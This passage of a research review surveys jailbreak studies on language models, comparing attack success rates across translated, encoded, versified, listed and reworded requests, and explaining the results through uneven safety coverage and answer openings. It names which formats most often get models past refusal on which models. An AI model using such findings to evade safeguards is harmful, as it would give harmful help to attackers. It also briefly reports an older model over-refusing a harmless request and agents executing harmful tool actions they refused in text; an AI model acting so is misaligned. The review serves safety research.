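The ASR is roughly a product of three shares:

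ASR = r × (1 − q) × u

Here r is the share of requests that the model can read, q is the share of readable requests that it refuses, and u is the share of the remaining readable requests that it answers with usable harmful content.

In *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages*, Anyanwu, Lemofouet and colleagues (2026) measured models' understanding separately from the harmfulness of their answers. They translated 400 harmful requests, many about Nigerian politics and ethnic groups, into Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin, a creole that shares much of its vocabulary with English. Two native speakers per language rated a sample of answers, which works out at 120 per model in each language. The table covers three of the six models.

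| Model | Language | Understood (%) | Refused (%) | ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | English | 99 | 34 | 13 |
| | Pidgin | 87 | 27 | 28 |
| | Yoruba | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-4o mini | English | 50 | 47 | 18 |
| | Pidgin | 55 | 37 | 23 |
| | Yoruba | 72 | 1 | 41 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | English | 98 | 69 | 13 |
| | Pidgin | 98 | 67 | 12 |
| | Yoruba | 92 | 55 | 6 |

Qwen3 gave almost no harmful answers in Yoruba because it barely understood the language. In Pidgin, which it mostly understood, its attack success rate (ASR) was 15 percentage points higher than in English, with a margin of error of about 10 points. GPT-4o mini almost stopped refusing in Yoruba, and its ASR more than doubled. Gemini understood Yoruba but still refused over half of the requests.

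The ratings of understanding are imperfect. GPT-4o mini scored only 50% in English, although it certainly reads the language. It refused 47% of the English requests, and the raters probably saw no sign of understanding in many of those refusals, though they did in most of Gemini's. The ratings can detect a failure as large as Qwen3's, but they are not accurate enough to compare models that both read the language.

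A model can fail to understand a language it was trained on. Aya 101's training covered 101 languages, including Yoruba, but the model understood only 28% of the Yoruba requests.

### Recognising harm without refusing

*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) examines whether three small open models from 2024 fail to detect the harm in requests written in languages such as Yoruba, or detect it and answer anyway. It sorts 23 languages by their share of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and classes those below 0.1% as low-resource. The models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in ten high-resource languages and 43.9% in six low-resource ones, including Yoruba and Swahili. Gemma-2-9B's refusal rate fell from 94.5% to 70.3%, and Qwen2.5-7B's from 85.6% to 28.8%.

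To measure whether a model registers harm, Aziz and colleagues averaged its internal activity over harmful requests and over harmless ones, using only high-resource languages. The difference between the two averages gives a direction v, and the score of any new request x is

s(x) = h(x) · v

where h(x) is the model's internal activity at the end of the request. The score still separated harmful from harmless requests in low-resource languages. In most languages, a randomly chosen harmful request outscored a randomly chosen harmless one more than 85% of the time. But harmful requests scored lower in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones, so fewer reached the range where these models normally refuse. When the team artificially raised the score, many of the refusals came back.

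Models that answer harmful prompts in a low-resource language often seem to detect the harm too weakly to refuse. The score could partly reflect differences in topic between the harmful and harmless sets. The test also counted refusals rather than harmful answers, so useless replies may account for some of the drop in the refusal rate from 87.9% to 43.9%.

### Translated and encoded requests in SORRY-Bench

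In 2024, Xie and colleagues translated the 440 SORRY-Bench requests into five languages and encoded them in four ways. The table shows the ASR on the plain requests and the format effects in percentage points. The last column shows the range over the four encodings.

| Model | Plain (%) | French | Chinese | Marathi | Tamil | Malayalam | Encodings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30 | +2 | +2 | 0 | +1 | −4 | −30 to +16 |
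| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 16 | +5 | +7 | +20 | +22 | +21 | −16 to −14 |
| Llama-3-8B | 22 | +5 | +6 | +27 | +33 | +38 | −22 to −20 |
| Llama-3-70B | 35 | +8 | +4 | +22 | +34 | +26 | −35 to −32 |
| Gemma-7B | 18 | +8 | +13 | +60 | +56 | +55 | −18 |
| Vicuna-7B | 35 | +7 | +15 | −20 | −22 | −27 | −34 to −30 |
| Mistral-7B | 67 | +7 | +3 | −28 | −49 | −58 | −67 to −65 |
| OpenChat-3.5 | 68 | −1 | −3 | −24 | −41 | −53 | −68 to −67 |

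French and Chinese had little effect on most of these models, but the effect of Marathi, Tamil and Malayalam varied. Vicuna, Mistral and OpenChat could hardly use these three languages, and their ASR fell sharply. GPT-3.5, Gemma and the two Llama models understood them well enough to answer but refused much less often than in English. GPT-4o was about as likely to give a harmful answer in any of the five languages as in English.

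The encodings cut the ASR of every model except GPT-4o to 5% or less. Most of the models could not decode the requests and often produced nonsense, which Xie and colleagues count as refusal. So Mistral's fall from 67% to nearly zero reflects its inability to decode the requests rather than its safety training, much as Llama's endless hyphens lowered its score on SQL. On GPT-4o, two encodings raised the ASR by 12 and 16 points, and the other two lowered it by 20 and 30.

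Tests on harmless text support this explanation. *Should LLM Safety Be More Than Refusing Harmful Instructions?* (2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini could decode some simple encodings that are common in training data but struggled with all the harder ones. They also failed on one simple scheme. The paper attributes this to the scheme's rarity and to the encoded text being almost eight times as long in tokens.

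### African languages on newer models

*TukaBench* (Akinode, Li and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest recent test of translated prompts, covering seven African languages and 16 models. GPT-4.1 labelled each answer as harmful, refused or deflected. A deflected answer neither refuses nor helps, usually because the model misunderstood the prompt.

One part of the test translates 100 existing harmful requests without changing their content. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) in percent for the eight models with results in every language. The last column is the average share of deflected answers in the seven African languages, calculated from the published figures.

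| Model | English | Swahili | Hausa | Amharic | Xhosa | Igbo | Chichewa | Yoruba | Deflected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3 | 9 | 8 | 22 | 11 | 21 | 14 | 20 | 8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 8 | 4 |
| Grok 4.3 | 10 | 5 | 10 | 7 | 2 | 7 | 9 | 16 | 6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2 | 11 | 34 | 8 | 33 | 34 | 47 | 58 | 17 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1 | 5 | 6 | 3 | 9 | 14 | 8 | 8 | 18 |
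| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 10 | 7 | 3 | 7 | 8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 7 | 9 | 9 | 18 | 14 | 22 | 29 | 27 | 9 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 0 | 8 | 14 | 20 | 27 | 22 | 14 | 30 | 12 |

Claude Haiku 4.5's rise from 2% in English to 58% in Yoruba is far too large to be chance, though with 100 requests per cell, differences of a few points could be. GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.8 stayed at 10% or below in every language. Swahili, which has the most training data of the seven languages, had the smallest effects overall.

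The most vulnerable language also depends on the model. Amharic, the only one of the seven languages with a non-Latin script, had the highest attack success rate on GPT-4o and one of the lowest on Haiku. Haiku's low rate came from its safety training, since it refused 87% of the Amharic requests and deflected only 5%. It refused 20% of the Yoruba requests.

The other two parts of the test contain requests adapted to African settings and newly written ones about local institutions and conflicts. Across all three parts and all 16 models, the average refusal rate fell from 78.1% in English to 62.7% in African languages. Deflected answers rose by 14.0 percentage points and harmful answers by only 1.4. Akinode and colleagues conclude that misunderstanding is the main obstacle.

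Translation affected the simplest requests more strongly than that average suggests. Over the eight models in the table, it changed the rate of harmful answers by +10 points for the straight translations, +4 for the adapted requests and −1 for the new ones. In English, these models gave harmful answers to 3% of the first set, 15% of the second and 20% of the third. Akinode and colleagues find that culturally specific prompts draw more harmful answers than translated ones, but most of that difference is already present in English.

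Two controls support misunderstanding as a cause of the deflections. GPT-4o deflected 13% of harmless requests in English and 40% in Yoruba, so deflection isn't specific to harmful content. Mixing English into the African-language prompts reduced deflections, but the average ASR fell slightly on all six models tabulated. These models mostly refused requests once they understood more of them.

The exact rates are less reliable than the pattern. Three native speakers labelled 1,500 answers, and the judge, GPT-4.1, agreed with their majority on 65% of them. Agreement ranged from 57% in Amharic to 80% in Swahili. The speakers labelled 47% of GPT-4o's answers and 26% of GPT-5.2's as harmful. Both figures are well above the judge's overall rates for these models, but they come from only 50 prompts, which may be unusually difficult.

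### Human and machine translation

A bad translation can also make a request unreadable, and a poor answer then reflects the translation rather than the model. *Multilingual Jailbreaking of LLMs Using Low-Resource Languages* (Marx and Dunaiski, 2026) compared machine translation with native speakers. Its 55 conversations came from the same collection of 537 attacks that Ha and colleagues merged into single prompts. The study kept only conversations that survived machine translation into the target language and back especially well. Machine-translated conversations drew harmful answers 59.8% of the time, compared with 75.8% for conversations led by native speakers.

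| Language | Machine translation (%) | Human testers (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 72.7 | 88.1 | +15.3 |
| Afrikaans | 69.4 | 89.4 | +20.0 |
| Zulu | 49.1 | 61.7 | +12.7 |
| Xhosa | 45.7 | 58.0 | +12.3 |
| Swahili | 62.3 | 63.3 | +1.0 |

The rate rose by 15.3 points in English, which needed no translation, and by an average of 11.5 points in the four other languages. This undermines Marx and Dunaiski's explanation that the gain came from better translation.

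Besides translating, the human testers adapted each message to the model's last reply, while the automated version replayed a fixed script. They also decided themselves whether a conversation had succeeded, and they tested only three of the seven models, leaving out Claude 3.5 Haiku, the most resistant. Individual testers' success rates in Zulu ranged from 29% to 79%, so conversational skill evidently mattered a good deal. The paper's conclusion gives slightly different totals, 77.1% and 59.5%.

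The automated runs alone give better evidence that translation quality affects the results. Xhosa and Zulu had the worst machine translations, the lowest attack success rates and the most irrelevant answers. But they also have the least online text of the four languages, so the models may have answered poorly even with perfect translations. To separate these two explanations, a tester could send the same models a human and a machine translation of the same fixed script.

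Translated single prompts led to harmful answers far less often. On 47 requests that passed the same quality filter, only DeepSeek-V3 had a harmful-answer rate above 10%, with 17.4% in Zulu and 13.0% in Swahili. Most newer models in TukaBench also had low rates, but Haiku 4.5 did not.

### How good the answers are

The model has to recover the request and also produce a good answer while following an unusual format. Souly and colleagues found in 2024 that the jailbreaks best at getting past refusal tended to lower answer quality, which suggested that attackers who used elaborate encodings would get little of value.

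Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, tested whether that still holds. The team works at Anthropic and put 28 jailbreaks, 19 of them based on encodings, around harmless multiple-choice questions in biology. They measured the loss as a share of normal accuracy:

loss = (normal accuracy − accuracy under the jailbreak) / normal accuracy

Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy fell by 33.1% on average, or 20.4 percentage points. With thinking set to the maximum, Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy fell by 7.7%, or 7.1 percentage points.

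Much of the difference came from how well the models could decode the prompts. In transcripts from three models, success at decoding correlated strongly with correct answers (r = 0.79), and Opus 4.5 could decode several encodings that Haiku 4.5 couldn't. Jailbreaks without an encoding lowered the scores of every model above Haiku by less than 10%. Scores fell more on harder questions, by an average over all models of 21.8% on the test that needed the most reasoning and 12.0% on the one that needed the least.

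Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to count on poor answers as a safeguard. The evidence supports this advice for the best models and for questions that mainly need recall. The older view that poor answers are a safeguard still partly holds for smaller models, complicated encodings and long tasks. In a preliminary test of a version of Opus 4.6 on a multi-step task, the average loss was 40%.

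Multiple-choice tests also understate how much ability a model loses, because guessing earns some marks. On a test with four options, a drop from 62% to 42% removes about a third of the accuracy but more than half of the margin over guessing. The study covers only one family of models and assumes that losses on harmless questions carry over to harmful ones. Most of the 28 jailbreaks don't get past Anthropic's current guard models, so an attacker may not receive an answer even when the jailbreak would reduce its quality only slightly.

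### Why the effect can rise and then fall

As models improve, all three terms of the ASR formula can change, with some changes raising the ASR and others lowering it. For example, if a model gives harmful answers to 10% of plain requests but can decode only 5% of the same requests in some encoding, its ASR on the encoded requests is at most 5%, and the format effect is negative. If a later version has the same 10% rate on plain requests but decodes 80% of the encoded ones, refuses 30% of those and answers 80% of the rest usefully, its ASR is 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8, or about 45%, and the effect is +35 points. If the next version decodes every request but refuses 90%, its ASR is at most 10%, and the encoding no longer increases harmful answers.

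Researchers have measured both the rise and the fall in translation's effect across models, though never with one set of requests on a long series of models. In TukaBench's combined figures, the effect of African languages was −1.8 points on GPT-3.5, +7.0 on GPT-4o and +3.5 on GPT-5.2. GPT-3.5 deflected 44.1% of the African-language requests, GPT-4o 15.8% and GPT-5.2 7.6%. The rise in the effect from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o is about as large as its margin of error when all translations of a request are cautiously counted as a single observation.

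The fall from 7.0 to 3.5 is within the margin, and the test's design may have contributed to it. The team dropped newly written prompts that GPT-5.2 easily refused, which probably raised that model's English baseline. The team did not filter the straight translations this way, and their effect fell from +12 points on GPT-4o to +2 on GPT-5.2. That fall of about 10 points is slightly more than the margin of about 9. GPT-5.2 refused about 93% of these translated requests, so the low rate reflects its safety training.

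A model's place on the curve also depends on the language. GPT-3.5 showed no rise in the African languages but a rise of about 20 points in Marathi, Tamil and Malayalam on SORRY-Bench. Other model families don't follow the curve closely. The effect was −1.3 points on Grok 3, −14.1 on Grok 4 and −6.3 on Grok 4.3. It was −10.5 points on Gemma 3 and +1.2 on Gemma 4.

Refusals of the newly written Amharic requests rose from 37% with Grok 3 to 54% with Grok 4.3, while deflections fell from 50% to 27%. Harmful answers also rose, from 13% to 18%, though that increase is about the margin of error.

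The evidence on encodings covers only the stage where their effect grows as models get better at reading them. The older models in SORRY-Bench could not read the encoded requests, GPT-4o could read some of them and gave more harmful answers, and newer Claude models decode more and lose less accuracy. None of these studies tests successive models on the same encoded harmful requests and records understanding and refusal separately, so they don't show whether the effect of encodings has begun to fall, as the effect of translation has on GPT-5.2.

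## Why a change of format changes the answer

Models often fail to refuse a reformatted request even when they can read it and would refuse the plain version. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) offered two explanations that researchers still use. The first is that safety training may cover fewer kinds of text than general training, so refusal doesn't carry over to unusual formats. The second is that a format may create a conflict between following instructions and refusing harmful requests, both of which the model has learned to do. Later experiments give some support to both explanations and show that much can depend on the first word of the answer.

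### Uneven coverage and competing aims

A model's general training data includes program code, database manuals, poetry and text in dozens of languages. Developers then use a much smaller set of examples, most of them probably ordinary sentences, to teach it to refuse harmful requests. The model can therefore learn to process a format that appears in none of its refusal examples. Wei and colleagues call this "mismatched generalization".

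Their other explanation, "competing objectives", can apply even when the prompt's form is ordinary. Suppose a prompt tells the model to begin its answer with a cheerful sentence of agreement. The instruction is harmless in itself, and training penalises a model for ignoring harmless instructions. Once the model has written that sentence, it is unlikely to refuse, because text that starts that way rarely turns into a refusal, so the model may answer even if it detects the harm in the request.

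The table applies this reasoning to four formats.

| Format | Prediction from uneven coverage | Prediction from competing aims |
|---|---|---|
| Lists | Small effect, because lists are common and the words stay the same | Larger effect if the prompt demands a list as the answer |
| Code | Moderate effect, varying with how much code the safety training included | Larger effect if the model has to complete or run something |
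| Queries | Large effect on models that read queries well, until developers cover them | Large effect, because a query calls for rows of data and leaves no place for a refusal |
| Verse | Large effect on models that understand the poem | Small effect, because a poem adds no rival instruction |

Verse provides the best evidence for distinguishing between uneven coverage in safety training and competing objectives, and the 35-point average rise across 25 models fits uneven coverage. The results for queries fit both explanations. Lists gave mixed results, and the largest test of them had no plain baseline, so they are weak evidence for either. The explanations are flexible enough that JSON can fall under both. Wei and colleagues name it as an unusual output format that safety training may not cover, but they also use it in a method that imposes a style on the answer, which they class under competing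 objectives.

In their own 2023 tests, they gave GPT-4 and Claude v1.3 32 harmful requests and labelled the answers by hand. When the prompt included rules banning typical refusal phrases, GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 8 of the 32 requests. It gave none when the rules encouraged those phrases instead, a difference that chance is unlikely to explain. Telling the model to open with an agreeable sentence drew harmful answers to 7 requests, compared with 2 for a neutral greeting. With so few requests, chance could produce that gap.

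The main example of uneven coverage was an encoding that GPT-4 could read and GPT-3.5 mostly couldn't. It succeeded on 34% of requests with GPT-4 and 3% with GPT-3.5, and 91% of GPT-3.5's answers were unclear. When only the request was encoded and GPT-4 could answer in plain English, the attack succeeded on 3 requests (9%), compared with 1 for plain requests. Most of the effect therefore depended on encoding the answer as well as the request.

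Claude v1.3 refused every role-play attack. It also refused a harmless control request in the same role-play, and this over-refusal suggests that its developer had trained it against that kind of prompt. The training did not protect the model against other methods, at least one of which succeeded for each of the 32 requests.

### Teaching a model a form it has never seen

Outsiders don't know which formats the safety training of GPT-4 or Claude included, which is why Wei and colleagues call their confirmation "indirect". Li, Sovrano and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Alignment–Utility Asymmetry under Semantic-Preserving Transformations*, avoided this problem by inventing a form of text and teaching it to the models. They applied one fixed letter-substitution rule to whole requests and answers. Before they taught GPT-4.1 mini this form, it scored 0% on exam questions written in it and gave no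 harmful answers.

They then fine-tuned five models, training them further on examples in the new form, and measured both task skill and safety. Skill is the average score on three sets of 100 exam questions in general knowledge, science and arithmetic. Safety is measured by the ASR on 100 AdvBench requests. The team decoded each transformed answer before scoring it, and the figures are percentages averaged over three runs.

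| Model after fine-tuning | Skill, plain | Skill, transformed | ASR, plain | ASR, transformed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 52 | 58 | 4 | 68 |
| Gemma-7B | 57 | 49 | 19 | 70 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68 | 38 | 4 | 67 |
| Mistral-7B | 53 | 51 | 80 | 78 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 78 | 77 | 13 | 74 |

In the new format, the models mostly stopped refusing but mostly kept their skills, except for Qwen's arithmetic. Mistral isn't really an exception, because it already answered 80% of the plain requests and so had few refusals to lose.

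These figures overstate the effect, because a tenth of the training data was harmful examples in the new form, so the models had partly learned the behaviour being tested. Li and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment on Llama-3-8B with harmless examples only. Its skill was almost identical in the two forms, at 59.7% and 59.6%, but its ASR was 1.7% on plain requests and 40.3% on transformed ones. The model still gave no harmful answer to most transformed requests, so refusal carried over to some extent, but far less completely than skill.

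This is the most direct test of uneven coverage so far, because the researchers know exactly what the model saw in the new form. But the harmless examples all showed the model answering, so it may have learned to always answer text in this form, rather than just failing to extend its refusals to it. Teaching a model the rule through translation exercises alone, with no requests or answers to them, would help to distinguish these two explanations.

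The effect did not require fine-tuning. Gemini 3 Flash learned the rule from examples in the prompt, and its exam scores in the new format stayed within 7.3 points of its scores on plain prompts. Its attack success rate rose from 2.3% to 43.0%, while Claude Sonnet 4's rose from 0% to 12.0%.

Other trained behaviour also weakened when questions were transformed. Gemini sided with a user's stated opinion over the reference answer 68.7% of the time, compared with 52.0% for plain questions. It gave stereotyped answers to questions that had no supported answer 15.7% of the time, up from 2.0%. These changes are what one would expect if training in good conduct in general covers less text than training in skills. A conflict between obeying and refusing would not explain them.

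If a model must be able to read a prompt to answer it harmfully, damaging the text should lower both the attack success rate (ASR) and the exam scores. Deleting 40% of the text lowered both, and the ASR on Llama-3-8B fell to 0.7%. Inserting the same amount of noise brought the exam scores close to zero, but the ASR was still 36.0%. A model needs nearly every word to answer an exam question, but it may be able to guess a request from a few recognisable words. The judge may also have accepted answers that only loosely matched the request.

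All of this concerns letter-by-letter codes. Li and colleagues tried two other substitution rules and got similar results, but nobody has run the same experiment with verse, queries or lists.

### Why the opening of an answer matters

A language model writes an answer one token at a time, and each choice depends on the prompt x and on everything it has written so far. The probability of a whole answer y is the product of these choices:

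P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × P(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

An early word therefore affects everything after it. An answer that begins "I'm sorry" will probably continue as a refusal, and one that begins "Here are the steps" probably won't.

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) argues that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer. It compared the token probabilities of Llama and Gemma models of that time before and after safety training, position by position, and found the largest differences in those first few tokens. When the researchers forced both versions of a model to begin with a refusal phrase, the version without safety training looked almost as safe as the other on some measures of harm, so much of the visible difference lay in how the answer began. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) cites later work in which refusals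 usually began within the first 20 tokens.

The 2025 paper *Any-Depth Alignment* shows that a harmful opening can cause a model to produce more harmful text. Researchers wrote the beginning of a harmful answer and let the model continue. As this opening grew to as many as 2,500 tokens, the refusal rate fell to between about 0% and 15%. When they inserted the marker that normally opens the model's turn, refusals returned to 90% or more, although the harmful text was still there. The models could still refuse, but did so mainly at what looked like the start of an answer.

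A format can change how an answer begins even when the prompt doesn't dictate the first words. A table usually begins with a column heading and a function call with code, and an apology would be unusual in either place. This would link competing aims to the results on required answer formats, but testing the link requires examining how the answers begin.

### Scoring each possible opening

Zhou and Wang ran such a test with 100 harmful requests on three recent open models, Gemma 3 (12 billion parameters), Gemma 4 (31 billion) and Qwen3.8-27B. They gave each model every request in its plain form and in nine altered versions. For each prompt, they listed the 100 most likely first tokens, forced the model to begin with each one in turn, and sampled 100 continuations. This produced up to 10,000 answers per prompt and about 30 million in all.

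All answers that begin with the same token form a branch. The branch score is the share of them that the judge considers harmful:

h(v) = harmful continuations after opening v / all continuations after opening v

Zhou and Wang average these scores in two ways. The weighted average counts each opening by π(v), the probability that the model would choose it:

weighted risk = Σ π(v) × h(v)

This approximates the ordinary ASR for one random answer. The unweighted average counts every opening equally:

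unweighted risk = (1/100) × Σ h(v)

For example, if a model begins 95% of its answers with "I" and 5% with "Here", and 2% of the "I" answers and 90% of the "Here" answers are harmful, the risk weighted by how often the model uses each opening is 6.4%. The unweighted risk, which counts the two openings equally, is 46%. The model is fairly safe only because it seldom starts with "Here".

The three models often had such risky openings among their less likely ones. Zhou and Wang looked at the plain requests for which the most likely opening led to no harmful answer in the sample. On Gemma 4, 64 of these 94 requests had at least one other opening, among the 100 most likely, that led to a harmful answer at least half the time. The figure was 34 of 64 on Gemma 3 and 30 of 87 on Qwen. Some of these openings are so unlikely that users would almost never see them.

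The judge, Qwen3.8-27B, was also one of the tested models. It counted any attempt to comply as harmful, even a vague or incorrect one, so the rates are a poor measure of how useful the answers were.

### How a prompt change alters the opening

Changing a prompt can lead to harm through the first word of the answer in three ways. It may make the model start with a word that was already risky under the plain request. It may make harmful text follow a word that was already available. Or it may introduce a word that was not among the 100 most likely first words under the plain request. Zhou and Wang sorted into these three groups every case in which the most likely first word under a changed prompt led to harm at least half the time.

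| Model | Cases (of 900) | Opening already risky (%) | Same opening, newly risky (%) | New opening (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 416 | 18.8 | 38.2 | 43.0 |
| Gemma 4 | 209 | 13.4 | 11.0 | 75.6 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 67 | 10.4 | 56.7 | 32.8 |

When a change of format changes Gemma 4's answer, the answer usually begins with a new opening. Qwen more often begins with the same words but continues them differently. The change rarely just makes the model more likely to use an opening that was already likely to lead to a harmful answer.

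On Gemma 4, at least 126 of the 158 new openings come from the six changes that don't dictate how the answer starts or what format it takes. The other three changes have such low harmful rates that they can account for at most about 32 of the 209 cases.

A new opening still does not prove a cause. A request in Classical Chinese may get an answer that begins with a Chinese character, and a question about history may get one that begins with a date. Zhou and Wang describe their categories as observations of how the openings relate, not as a causal breakdown.

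The next table gives both averages for Gemma 4, the only model for which the paper reports them by format. It also gives the rank of each change on all three models, where 1 is the most harmful.

| Prompt change | Weighted risk, Gemma 4 (%) | Unweighted risk, Gemma 4 (%) | Rank, Gemma 3 | Rank, Gemma 4 | Rank, Qwen3.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain request) | 4 | 14 | – | – | – |
| Learner's questions | 63 | 71 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
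| Past tense | 58 | 73 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Ban on refusal phrases | 34 | 56 | 6 | 3 | 4 |
| Classical Chinese | 28 | 35 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| Encoding | 9 | 22 | 8 | 5 | 3 |
| Fixed affirmative sentence | 7 | 8 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Dictated opening in a compliant style | 6 | 7 | 4 | 7 | 8 |
| Answer in JSON | 3 | 3 | 9 | 8 | 9 |
| Role-play | 2 | 19 | 3 | 9 | 6 |

The weighted risk, averaged over the nine changes, was 46.8% on Gemma 3, 23.4% on Gemma 4 and 7.9% on Qwen. Learner's questions and the past tense were the two highest-ranked changes on every model. The earlier tests of rewording showed that these two are also the most likely to alter what is being requested, and the lenient judge would not have detected a milder answer.

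With these two changes, most openings led to harmful answers on Gemma 4, even openings the model would rarely choose. The changes must therefore affect how the model continues its answer, not only which word it starts with.

On Gemma 4, the dictated openings had a lower unweighted risk than the plain request, the opposite of what we would expect from competing aims. The model refused more readily even when the researchers forced a different first word. Perhaps safety training now covers this well-known trick, and that coverage outweighs the competition between aims, but the researchers did not test this.

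In a simulation, Zhou and Wang made risky openings much less likely without changing anything else. The average risk fell by about half on both Gemma models (from 46.8% to 23.4% and from 23.4% to 11.9%) and by almost nine-tenths on Qwen (from 7.9% to 1.0%). A good part of the risk depended on how the answer began. A larger share of the risk remained on the Gemma models, where about nine in ten of the measured openings were risky under the most harmful format changes.

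### The earlier evidence on lists

Two studies from 2024, both on models that are now old, connect lists with compliance. In *What is in Your Safe Data?*, He, Xia and Henderson (2024) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmless question-and-answer pairs. This raised the model's attack success rate (ASR) on 520 AdvBench requests from 0% to 13.0%, averaged over five runs. When they repeated the training with the same answers rewritten as lists, the ASR was 55.5%. Training on 100 openly harmful examples instead gave 65.8%.

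The comparison is a controlled experiment, because the questions were the same and only the form of the answers changed. He et al. offer two conjectures about the cause. Training on lists moved the model's parameters in a direction slightly closer to that of training on harmful examples, though the similarity was only 0.05, where 1 means identical. It may also have taught the model to begin its answers with "1." instead of an apology.

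However, the lists were in the training answers, and the harmful requests in the test were ordinary sentences. The result therefore shows that training this model to write lists made it refuse less, but not that an unaltered model refuses less when a user writes a list. The effect also isn't specific to lists, since training on 100 harmless mathematics examples raised the attack success rate to 56.3%.

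Lin, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *Single Character Perturbations Break LLM Alignment*, came closer to testing a prompt effect because they did not change the models' parameters. They added one character to the end of the chat template, the fixed text that surrounds a user's message. That character rarely appears as a separate token, and when it does, the next token is most often a number. The share of 100 harmful requests that the model did not refuse rose from 3% to 100% for Vicuna-7B, from 8% to 62% for ChatGLM-6B and from 21% to 58% for Mistral-7B. It stayed at 0% for Llama-2-7B and reached only 3% for Llama-3-8B.

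The openings of the answers changed in the same pattern. No model began with a number until the extra character was added, and then many did, though the two Llama models did not. This fits the idea that starting a list keeps a model from refusing. However, Lin and colleagues did not test forcing a number as the first token while leaving the template unchanged, and some other characters also worked. They detected refusals by matching phrases, which gave the right result for 74 of the 80 answers checked. Users of a hosted chatbot can't normally edit the template.

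### Verse and the model's attention

*Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs* examines why one model, Qwen3-14B, gives more unsafe answers when requests are written as verse. The model was given about 1,200 requests in each form, and it answered 10.4% of the prose versions and 46.9% of the poems unsafely. The researchers then examined the model's attention, the weights that determine how much each new token draws on each earlier one.

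The researchers recorded these attention weights over the first 50 tokens of every answer and condensed them into 72 numbers per prompt. Each number measures how much one group of the model's layers attended to one type of text, such as figurative language or punctuation, during one stretch of the answer. Using these numbers, simple classifiers distinguished verse from prose with 98.5% accuracy. Within each form, they distinguished safe answers from unsafe ones with only about 66% accuracy. For the poems, always guessing "safe" would have been 53% accurate.

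The paper concludes that the model clearly detects the poetic form, and it attributes the failure to a weak link between processing the style and detecting the harm. The finding that the model detects the form is sound but not surprising. The poems were on average 3.3 times as long as the prose requests, and punctuation was the strongest clue to the form, so almost any record of the model's activity would have been enough to tell them apart.

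The weak result for safety is harder to interpret. The attention data covered the first fifty tokens, and by then a model has usually either refused or begun to comply. A measure that barely detects a refusal already in progress may be too coarse, and it can't show that attention plays no part.

The same paper also edited the poems directly, which gives better evidence about causes, though it tested only 30 pairs. Removing a single poetic device from a poem or adding one to prose changed the safety result in about 16% of cases. Removing rhyme led to refusals for 5 of 30 poems. Adding rhyme to prose made 7 of 30 answers unsafe, but in all seven cases, the rhyme had required replacing alarming words with milder synonyms. Putting the alarming words back into the poems changed the results consistently, while swapping one neutral word for another did not.

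That suggests vocabulary matters more than metre or rhyme, which fits how the poems were made, since DeepSeek-R1 wrote them under instructions to mask the original request. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) limits this explanation. It compared harmful requests that contain typical trigger words with harmful requests that lack them, and the model refused 100% of both. Alarming words did matter in harmless prompts, and the model refused 59% of those that contained them.

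These were ordinary, openly harmful requests, and refusal was at its maximum, so a small effect of vocabulary would not have been visible. Removing alarming words is apparently not enough by itself to get an answer. When verse removes them, it also gives the request an unusual form and often makes it vaguer, and the 30 pairs are too few to separate the effects of these three changes.

### Which explanations have causal evidence

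A signal inside a model can predict refusal without causing it. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) shows this for agents that refuse a harmful request in text but carry it out when they have tools. In every model tested, a weaker internal refusal signal went with unsafe tool use. When one unsafe case and one safe case were compared at random, the unsafe case had the weaker signal 76% to 86% of the time. Removing the signal reduced refusals of harmful text requests in Command-R and, to a lesser extent, in Mistral and Llama, but increased them in Qwen and Gemma. The paper calls the signal a "partial mediator", and no single internal signal explains refusal in all these models.

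The strongest causal evidence is for the role of the answer's opening. When researchers forced models to begin their answers in particular ways, the harmfulness of the rest changed too. This happened on several models and with several methods. It is still unclear how much of a given format's effect comes from changing the opening. On Gemma 4, much of the effect of learner's questions and the past tense evidently comes from something else.

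The uneven coverage explanation has causal support for one invented code on Llama-3-8B, where skill learned from harmless examples carried over and refusal mostly lagged behind. For translation, the harm signal experiment by Aziz and colleagues causally supports a related explanation, that models detect the harm too weakly to refuse. For SQL, code and verse, the results are consistent with uneven coverage but don't establish it as the cause, because nobody has tested whether varying the safety training changes the format effect. Claude's refusals of requests in newly invented syntaxes also show that safety training doesn't have to include each format to cover it.

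There is causal evidence that competing aims change the answer when a prompt gives direct orders about refusing, as in the 2023 test of reversed rules on GPT-4. It is plausible but untested that a query or a form creates the same conflict by its shape alone. The same is true of lists in prompts, because the controlled experiment changed the training answers, not the prompts. For verse, the small test of vocabulary provides causal evidence, but the attention patterns show only that the model processes poems and prose differently.

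## Why the ranking of formats differs between models

Published results show that some pairs of formats rank differently on different models, so a tester can't assume that the most harmful format on one model is also the most harmful on the others. One way to judge how firmly the results support this is to start with a statistical model in which each format has the same effect on every language model, then look for results it cannot produce. This also helps distinguish a language model that is more vulnerable in general from one that is vulnerable to different formats.

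### One effect per format

Stanford's AIMS Lab, a group that works on measuring AI systems, fitted such a statistical model to answers from SORRY-Bench, which Xie and colleagues had labelled by hand:

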